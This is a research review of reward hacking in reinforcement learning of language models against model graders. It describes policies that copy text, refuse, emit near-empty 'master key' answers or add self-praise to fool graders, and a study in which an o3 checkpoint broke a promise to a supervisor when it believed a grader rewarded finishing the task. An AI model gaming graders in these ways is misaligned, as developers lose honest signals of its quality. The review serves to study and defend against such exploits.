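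A common remedy, a capped format penalty, made the copying worse. In a controlled comparison over six matched seeds, the copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when the pipeline only cleaned the outputs. One possible reason is that copied text is already well formed, so copying is an easy way to avoid the penalty. Another is that once every answer in a group has the maximum penalty, the penalty cancels out when the answers are compared, and only the reward for copying separates them. Removing the cap would help distinguish these explanations.

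The grader's average score can also hide the problem by leaving out answers that received no score. RAGAS, a widely used set of measures for retrieval systems, gave no faithfulness score for 28 to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% for the original models. If 35% of answers have no score and the rest average 0.95, the reported average is 0.95, but it would be 0.62 if the missing scores counted as zero.

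*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports an experiment closer to real training against a grader, because the reward came from an automatic checker that looked for support in the documents. After GRPO training, Qwen3.5-9B's average reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 73.5 words to 13.7. A penalty for copying reduced the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions. Since training against the checker itself also led to copying, Nagori's result is less likely to depend entirely on the lexical proxies.

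### What a reference grader can prove

In terms of the earlier equation, and leaving out noise, the change in each grader's average over a training run is

change in training grade = change in quality + change in training grader's bias

change in reference grade = change in quality + change in reference grader's bias

If the training grade rises by 3 points and the reference grade falls by 1, the two graders' biases have moved 4 points apart, so at least one grader must have become less accurate about this policy. If there is no reason to think the reference grader penalises the policy's new style, the likely explanation is that quality fell and the policy exploited the training grader.

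No such gap appears when both graders share a bias, as in the earlier example of two graders that reward the same style. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy shows that this can happen in practice, even when the reference grader is far larger than the training grader. A fall in the reference grade is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a rise is much weaker evidence of success.

How well a second grader guards against exploits of the first depends on how the two are related. *MEMENTO* (2026), on agents that work through long documents, reports frequent reward hacking in early experiments. It used Qwen3-14B as the grader in training and the much larger Qwen3-235B in evaluation, so that exploits of the first would not inflate the reported accuracy. This guards against weaknesses specific to the smaller model, but the two models come from the same series and may well share other weaknesses.

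Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is better because it draws on three companies. Its members also agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. A credit given by the training grader counts as wrong only if all three members reject it, so one member that is lenient in the same way can hide an error. GPT-5.4 is the most likely to do so, since the training graders also come from OpenAI. The team calls its exploitation rates lower bounds, which is right unless the three members share a mistaken reason for rejecting an answer.

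The direction of a gap between the grader's reward and the true reward matters as well as its size. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training runs in which a program could calculate the true reward exactly. When random errors made the training grader too harsh, its reward fell faster than the true reward, so the trained policy was better than the grader's reward indicated. Checking only for disagreement between the two rewards would have flagged a run that was doing comparatively well.

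Known correct answers provide a more independent check on a policy's answers than a second grader does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a policy answers short factual questions or says that it does not know. The policy scores 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 if it says that it does not know. One Qwen grader at its default setting accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained against it learned to answer every question.

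Suppose the grader accepts 75% of answers, but only 40% are correct. Guessing earns 0.75 on average during training, more than the 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Scored against the correct answers, guessing would earn only 0.4. Checking against an answer key would reveal this problem, but a second lenient grader would also reward guessing.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses no other grader. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability, which they call the self-internalization gap, is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. This could help a developer decide when to stop training. But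 the gap measures how well the policy follows the rubric as the policy interprets it, so it would not reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

The simplest check is to read some of the answers. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one case. For a fault in 1% of answers, the chance is only 26%. Liu and colleagues' policy refused so consistently that reading a single output would have raised suspicion. A reader could much more easily miss a false medical claim in a fluent answer.

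All these checks become less informative if a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to graders. Training gpt-oss-120b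 to exploit its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The late checkpoint also broke the promise almost as often before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it kept the promise more often once it believed honesty was rewarded. High grades from a reference grader would be weak evidence of how a reward-seeking model behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.

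## Which weakness of a grader a model exploits first

A grader may wrongly accept many kinds of answer, but a policy trained against it often exploits only one or two. Tests of the grader alone can't tell a developer which, because a policy earns nothing from an answer it never writes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin combine the grader's mistakes with the policy's habits in a measure called exposure:

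exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the grader wrongly accepts it

A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per step at the start of training. Suppose each step has 256 answers. A pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the grader accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1. A pattern that the policy produces 0.3% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The first pattern earns over four times as many undeserved rewards, though someone who tested only the grader would worry more about the second.

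### Testing exposure with planted patterns

Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested the measure on a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which solved maths problems with whole-number answers. Graders compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers listed 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a lone brace, random characters and a bare claim to be correct. Many were nearly empty, like answers that graders had accepted in earlier tests.

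Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 patterns, so even a grader that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They made three starting policies and rotated the percentages so that every pattern had each percentage once. A grader's weaknesses stayed the same across the three policies while the policies' habits changed, which let the team separate the two factors.

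Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often each policy produced it. They then trained each policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with the grader's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven graders and included three control runs without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

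The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and the table shows how often each measure had ranked the first exploited pattern highest.

| Measure taken before training | Correct, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| How often the grader accepts the pattern | 6 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither factor alone. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. One grader, fine-tuned to check answers, was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the original in one.

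Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation, with the number of steps before it began roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The team's fitted curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and about step 410 for an exposure of 0.7, which is after these runs had ended.

These results are strong evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence for multiplying them with equal weight. The team found that a formula giving the policy's habits about half as much weight as the grader's mistakes, or over one and a half times as much, would also have ranked every winner first. The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent tests.

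### Predictions for ten further runs

The team then recorded predictions of which pattern the model would exploit first in ten more runs. In four, they repeated an earlier run but rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a weakness. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four, and predictions based on the grader's acceptance rate alone were correct in none. Two of the three correct predictions were fairly easy, because the rule blocked a pattern other than the one exploited first in the original run, and the model exploited that same pattern first again. In the third, the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited first, and the model turned to the one with the next-highest exposure. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited first, it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other.

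In the other six runs, planted patterns made up less of the fine-tuning data (3% to 3.8%), and each starting policy had only two of them. The team chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure but the other scored higher on one of the two factors. In one run, the policy produced the first pattern 2.1% of the time and the grader accepted it 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% and 90% for the second. The first pattern had the higher exposure, 3.3 against 1.4, and the policy exploited it first.

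Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs. Random guessing would do this only 1 time in 64, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the pattern exploited first always had at least 2.3 times the exposure of the other, so the runs don't show how well the measure works when two patterns have similar exposure. Exploitation also began within the predicted range of steps in every run, although the ranges were wide (43 to 151 in one case) and it always began earlier than the central estimate.

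### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited a pattern in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. Some patterns did not spread on the easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

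The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share q of a group of eight. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 and the 8 appear because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the grader accepts, but only 0.72 if the grader accepts five. A lone brace may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward on a hard problem, whereas on an easy one several correct answers usually earn it too.

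Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted exploit was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. It would still be about twice as large in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

Rejections matter too, because each one makes the pattern less likely. If the grader accepts a pattern at rate f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

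(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Training reinforces the pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. If the grader accepts the pattern 60% of the time (f) and the policy's answers overall 20% of the time (q), the expression is 1.0 and the pattern spreads. If q is 65%, the expression is about −0.1 and training makes the pattern slightly rarer. Easy problems, where q is high, are therefore safer, but a pattern accepted 90% of the time would still spread when q is 65%.

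This also explains the one failed prediction. The grader accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's average advantage by how often the policy produced it. On the 24 runs with their four main graders, this score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in 99.3% of comparisons. Exposure did so in 97.4%, and the grader's acceptance rate in 93.7%.

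The effect of difficulty is less certain than the formula. The hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of two sources, so the problems may have differed in more than difficulty. The team checked that the gap in advantage held within one source, but did not train on problems from that source alone.

The same condition determines whether another exploit later replaces the first. In four of the low-dose runs, the grader accepted the pattern that initially lost more often than the one that won. In three of those four, the losing pattern had replaced the winning one by step 300. Once the winning pattern makes up most of a group, q rises towards that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can gain. Exposure therefore predicts which exploit a policy adopts first, but the policy may end up with a different one.

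### One wrong answer on many prompts

An average acceptance rate also doesn't show how the grader's mistakes are spread across prompts. A grader with a 30% average could accept a pattern 30% of the time on every prompt, or always on 30% of prompts and never on the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether this matters by training a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications. An automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors fixed.

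Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of those the checker accepted. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. The network's true accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The network used the same parameters for every problem, so each time the checker rejected an answer on one problem, training also made that answer less likely on the others. The difference between the two cases disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

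The fall to 2.5% is clearer than the rise to 16.0%, which came largely from one of ten runs. But at a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten. Arithmetic with 100 possible answers is very different from essay grading, but the result suggests that developers should worry most about patterns that work on any prompt, such as a lone brace, or a layout or tone that the grader always favours.

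### Biases that accompany success

Wang and colleagues studied the timing of exploitation in CHERRL, where they add a known bias to an ordinary grader's score. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and they used Qwen3.5-27B both as the ordinary grader and to detect the feature that the bias favoured. The ordinary score ranged from 0 to 1, and an answer with the feature got an extra 0.5. The eight settings mentioned earlier combined four features with two tasks, and six of them led to reward hacking.

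The team dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two signals passed set thresholds: the gap between the total and ordinary scores, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. Because the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, the team tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

To explain the range, the team looked at whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Over the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio:

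odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers

If 20% of successful answers have the feature (odds of 1 to 4) and 10% of unsuccessful ones do (odds of 1 to 9), the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
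| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Healthcare | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Healthcare | Blessings and polite closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Exploitation began earlier when the feature appeared mostly in good answers. One plausible reason is that training reinforces the feature along with whatever made those answers good, even before the bonus for the feature has much effect.

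But the pattern rests on six runs. With so few, the rank correlation of −0.83 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the two self-praise runs contribute much of it. The team's figures also don't support its claim that the relationship held when it varied the size of the bonus in two of the settings. With a bonus of 0.3, the odds ratio was 0.88 for the three-part structure and 0.79 for the favoured words in healthcare, so the structure should have come first, but its onset was at step 316, compared with step 133 for the words. With a bonus of 1.0, the setting with the higher ratio again came later, at step 262 compared with step 70 for the other.

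A policy may exploit a feature more slowly if the feature is harder to write. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the three-part structure, which Qwen3-4B produced 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

An exploit that appeared later could do more damage. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned polite closings scored 43.2 and the one that learned favoured words scored 44.4, so both lost most of the benefit of training. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained policy, although it began hacking almost 400 steps later than the policy with polite closings. A developer who ranks weaknesses by how soon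 a policy will find them could therefore put the most harmful one last.

### How the two accounts fit together

Lyu and colleagues explain timing by how often a pattern earns an undeserved reward, and Wang and colleagues by how often it accompanies a deserved one. A simple model of training includes both. To a first approximation, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the share of answers with a feature grows in proportion to

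share × (average reward of answers with the feature − average reward of all answers)

The worthless patterns in the maths experiments contained no correct answers, so their average reward was the rate at which the grader wrongly accepted them. In CHERRL, answers with the feature received the bonus on top of the reward for their quality.

Under this model, quality seems to matter less in CHERRL than the odds ratios imply. Suppose answers with one rare feature are 0.1 better than average and answers with another are 0.1 worse. With the bonus, their leads are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first feature gets one and a half times the push. But a feature that starts in 10% of answers gets roughly ten times the push of one that starts in 1%. Rarity is the suspected reason two settings showed no hacking, and it might also explain part of the difference in onset among the other six. Wang and colleagues could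 check this by comparing each onset with how often the feature appeared in the first 60 steps.

Egashira and colleagues found independent evidence that both frequency and quality matter when they repeated their arithmetic experiment with many short phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect checker. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases could spread if they tended to appear in correct answers, but otherwise they died out.

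### Larger policies and unplanted weaknesses

The two main studies used policies of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and in both the researchers planted either the patterns or the bias. Reward hacking also occurs without planting. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed after the policy found a weakness by itself, mostly by giving empty answers. Only half of the runs collapsed, which suggests that chance plays a large part when a pattern starts out rare. Mahmoud and colleagues also planted nothing in their rubric experiments. When they repeated the medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly awarded new credits rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the smaller policy.

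These cases show that larger policies exploit graders and that policies find weaknesses unaided, but none included a test of whether exposure would have predicted the exploit. For the unplanted patterns in the maths experiments, the fitted curve would predict exploitation only after more than 10,000 training steps. That is far outside the data, and the estimate ignores how the policy's behaviour might change before then.

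Exposure also changes with newer graders. Lyu and colleagues considered using Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, but it accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never. Even at the policy's highest rate of producing those patterns, exposure would have stayed below 0.17, so they didn't train against it. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems. Newer graders can therefore still have even the crudest weaknesses, and one that rejects all 14 patterns may have weaknesses nobody has listed.

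### Exposure for subtle style edits

Exposure as Lyu and colleagues define it needs a clear pattern and a yes-or-no verdict. A grader that adds half a point for a cheerful tone is not wrongly accepting anything, so there is no false-acceptance rate to measure. But the simple model of training suggests a substitute. If a style appears in a share p of answers and adds b points to the grade, its initial push is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)b. Here are three styles with invented numbers:

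| Style | Share of answers, p | Added points, b | p(1 − p)b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 20% | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Cheerful tone | 2% | 1.5 | 0.029 |
| Long answers | 95% | 0.5 | 0.024 |

The model predicts that headings would spread fastest, although they have the smallest effect on the grade. Selection for length is weak because nearly every answer is already long, so there are few shorter answers for long ones to outscore.

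A developer can measure both quantities by sampling the policy's answers to find p, then grading matched versions with and without the style to find b. If grading noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two grades has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and 200 pairs would give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.05. The developer would need more pairs if the style's effect varied from answer to answer. The developer can predict which style will spread without knowing how much of b the style deserves.

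None of these studies has tested such a score, and it could fail in several ways. Styles overlap, so a policy may learn a combination whose effect is larger than the sum of its parts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge a small style bonus and changes the weights. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that this division can enlarge noise in the same way, and reports that removing it improved win rates and variety when the reward came from a trained reward model. A better version of the score would therefore use the advantages that GRPO would assign.

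The score, like style control, covers only the styles on its list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) corrected training using a fixed list of known exploits, then measured how often the policy used any exploit, listed or not. When the list covered only a small share of the exploits the policy used at the start of training, exploitation was still common at the end.

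## Which defences survive further optimisation

A list of known exploits protects a grader only from the exploits on the list, and other defences can fail in a similar way once a policy has had time to look for what they miss. To be useful in training, a defence has to meet three conditions:

- It still works when the search or the policy receives grades from the defended grader and can adapt to them.
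- The grader still ranks ordinary answers correctly.
- A developer can afford it for every grade in a run, which may need more than a million.

In many experiments, researchers find answers that fool an undefended grader, add a defence and grade the same answers again. This is a weak test because the answers were not optimised against the defended grader.

### Training the grader on adversarial examples

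A developer can retrain a grader on answers that fooled it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the paper that named the "master keys", did this with near-empty answers. The retrained grader should reject strings like those in its training data, but a new search may find others that fool it. Ordinary fine-tuning does not provide the same protection. In the maths experiments on exposure, the grader fine-tuned to check answers became more accurate but accepted a single brace as an answer far more often.

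Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protecting models that score text numerically, including reward models, against one attack also protects them against others. Some of their attacks take the rejected answer from a preference pair and swap its characters, words or tokens until it scores higher than the chosen answer. These attacks can try 256 candidates in each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 per answer, compared with 25 for BITE. When the attacks tried fewer candidates, the models looked more robust than they were. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

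To harden a model, the team altered answers in these ways during training and added a penalty whenever the altered version x′ outscored the original x:

penalty = w × max(0, r(x′) − r(x))²

Here r is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, an altered answer that scores 2.5 when the original scores 2.0 incurs a penalty of 0.25, while one that scores 1.8 incurs none.

Training reward models on one kind of attack often failed to protect them against others. Combining several kinds gave stronger protection and also improved the models' performance on their ordinary task. Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against the hardened reward models and report that the policies were better aligned and did less reward hacking. This is a suitable test of the defence because the policies could adapt to the hardened models. The amount of extra work is also reasonable,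 since it is done once, before any grading.

The results are less informative about style. Most of these attacks damage an answer or add something irrelevant, but BITE's edits often make the answer look tidier. The method closest to style neutrality taught models to give paraphrases similar scores, but it improved robustness so little that the team left it out of the combination. The experiments also used trained reward models, so a language model prompted to grade may respond differently.

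### Changing what the grader sees

A developer can vary the grading prompt so that a search cannot tune its answers to one wording. Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt and had the grader use one at random in each round of BITE. This reduced the average gain from 3.11 points to 1.77, a drop of less than half. The test was adaptive because BITE received grades from the defended grader throughout.

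The remaining 1.77 points may include more luck than before, because random prompts make grades noisier and BITE reports the highest grade it obtained. But a search could also adapt better than BITE did by averaging several grades for each version, as Kaneko's search does. It would need more grades, but it could still exploit any bias that all three prompts share.

A policy in training needs no such change, because a habit that appears in thousands of answers gets graded under all three prompts. Random prompts will therefore probably give less protection in a training run than against BITE. This would be easy to test, because random prompts add almost nothing to the cost of grading.

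Another option is to have a model rewrite every answer in a plain style before the grader sees it. This removed most of BITE's average advantage for single answers, but the averages hide large differences between individual answers:

| Answers after rewriting | Average grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, original | 6.29 | 2.63 |
| AlpacaEval, edited by BITE | 6.67 | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard, original | 5.45 | 2.84 |
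| Arena-Hard, edited by BITE | 5.51 | 1.14 |

Rewriting did not just undo BITE's edits, because the grades of the original and edited answers would then have similar spreads. The spreads differ so much that the gap between an edited answer's grade and its original's must have a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. Poor answers probably kept much of their gain while good ones lost points, so the average returned to near its original level but many individual grades did not.

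Rewriting also lowered the average grade of the original answers by 0.06 points on AlpacaEval and 0.64 on Arena-Hard. Part of that drop may be the removal of undeserved credit for style, but Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting can also distort normal answers and suppress legitimate signals of quality. Testing whether the grader still prefers better answers after rewriting would show how much accuracy it loses.

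Yang and colleagues rewrote only finished answers and did not run BITE with the rewriter in place. A search graded on the rewritten answers would keep only the edits that survive rewriting. Invented evidence might survive, because a model told to remove style is unlikely to delete a false claim. Rewriting also needs an extra model call for every answer, which adds little compute for a leaderboard but a lot in a long training run.

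### Limiting how far a policy moves

The usual defence during training is the KL penalty. It limits how much the model adopts a style the grader favours, but it doesn't change how the grader scores that style, and it slows useful learning as well as reward hacking.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured both effects in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward came either from a program that checked the answers or from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which graded each answer from 1 to 5 with the correct solution in its prompt. The table shows how many test problems the policies solved.

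| Training method | 0.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, grader | 1.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy learned to fool the grader and almost stopped solving problems. The penalty prevented that collapse, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the program gave the reward. A KL penalty is also not always enough to stop hacking. Liu and colleagues used one, and their policies still severely hacked the non-reasoning graders.

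Some developers periodically reset the starting model to the latest policy, as Zhang and colleagues did between rounds. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than any fixed penalty they tried when training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise, even though resets in theory weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model and should make reward hacking easier. The model's win rate against human summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, measured with the reward model that served as the true standard. The team attributes this to each period of training settling in a region where small changes to the policy made little difference to the reward.

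### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation aims for such regions directly. It maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two peaks both give a reward of 5, but one is narrow and the other broad. Slightly off the top, the gradient might have length 10 on the narrow peak and 0.1 on the broad one. With γ = 0.01, the penalties are 1 and 0.0001 respectively, so training favours the broad peak.

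This should help because exploits often stop working when the text changes slightly. An odd string of brackets may fool a grader only in a particular form, while a correct solution stays correct if a few words change. Ackermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, but it assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true rewards. Text doesn't fit those assumptions well, so the support for the method is mostly experimental.

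The algorithm estimates the effect of the penalty by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly in that direction and calculating the gradient again. In one setup, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so total training time rose by about 1%.

Gradient regularisation had the highest accuracy in every column of the table. The policy could adapt throughout training. A program measured the accuracy, so the gains cannot come from fooling another language-model grader. The figures for the 1.5B policy come from one run per method, and those for the 0.5B policy are averages of three. Both policies still did worse with the language-model grader than with the program, so the method reduced but did not eliminate the harm from the grader's errors.

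Evidence from less objective tasks is weaker. After training on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, while one trained with a KL penalty won 52.8%. GPT-4.1 Nano judged those comparisons, but it had also supplied the preference labels for the reward model.

A grader's style preferences may also be broad rather than fragile. If a grader adds half a point to any answer with headings, small changes to the wording leave the bonus intact, so the penalty does not discourage headings. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour broad but wrong peaks, although they did not observe this. Researchers could test this directly by training with gradient regularisation in CHERRL, which lets them add a bonus for self-praise or polite closings.

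### Rubric dropout

A rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step, including generic ones such as "well-organised". *Rubric Dropout* describes a method that leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, choosing a new share at each step. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. At least three criteria always count towards the reward. The grader still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no grading compute.

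Dropout doesn't change which answers training favours on average, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It does add noise, and it adds more when an answer's lead comes from fewer criteria. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is kept independently with 50% probability, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and 1.6 for the second. The extra noise may slow exploits that satisfy only one or two criteria. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

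The team trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference grader, scored answers to separate test questions. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last column is the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the reference grader rejected.

| Task and share of criteria dropped | Peak reference score | Average, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited |
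|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, about half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The advantage persisted when the team continued training for two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than briefly delay the decline.

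Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The science policy trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak, about ten points more than the dropout policy averaged late in training. The peak is the best of about 30 evaluations, so some of that gap is luck, but probably not all of it. A developer with a reference grader should therefore use it to decide when to stop. Dropout is most useful for limiting the damage if training continues too long.

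Most settings had only one run. When the team repeated the run with the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and half the criteria dropped, the late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference larger than most of the gains the paper reports. The single run without dropout averaged 23.2%. Still, dropout did better than no dropout in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, so it probably has some benefit.

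Rubrics often contain near-copies of the same criterion. If each of two copies has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so both copies disappear 50% of the time. This reportedly raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the later pair of repeated runs, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

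None of this corrects a grader that makes the same mistake on nearly every criterion. If the grader scores more generously across the whole rubric when an answer praises itself, the policy earns undeserved credit no matter which criteria remain.

### Checks before training

Developers can audit a grader for weaknesses before training a policy against it. The audit should run the grader with the same prompt, settings and answer-extraction method that training will use, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did.

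Fuzzing automates the search for patterns to audit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a fuzzer for programs that check maths answers, tool calls and code. It generates adversarial answers, runs each through the checker under test and a stricter checker, and records where their verdicts differ. A language-model grader usually has no exact checker to compare it with, but a developer can start from answers known to be bad, such as solutions with a wrong result, and count every acceptance as an error.

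Such checks are worthwhile even when the reward comes from a program. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 28.5% had tests that accepted an incorrect solution. A fuzzer or an audit can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none rules out only the patterns tested.

### Checks during training

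A stronger grader can check some of the answers during training and correct their rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) analyses how to do this on a limited budget. If an exploit earns a from the cheap grader, and the stronger one catches it with probability p and changes its reward to c, its expected reward is

a − p(a − c)

With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 20%, the exploit still earns 0.8 on average, which may be more than an honest attempt earns. Lowering c to −4 would bring the average to 0. Checking a fifth of the answers can therefore remove the incentive to use the exploit if the penalty is large enough, but occasional large penalties make training noisier. The calculation assumes that the stronger grader recognises the exploit. A policy could still learn exploits that fool both graders.

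A developer can instead keep a grader out of training and use it only to check the result, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. The reserved grader becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between runs, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Keeping another grader for the final check avoids the error from selecting on luck, but not biases that the graders share.

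Reading the grader's explanations was an unreliable way to detect BITE's edits. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini flag explanations that seemed to focus on style. On AlpacaEval, it flagged about 80% of them whether or not BITE had edited the answer. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% of explanations for edited answers and 6.4% of those for the originals.

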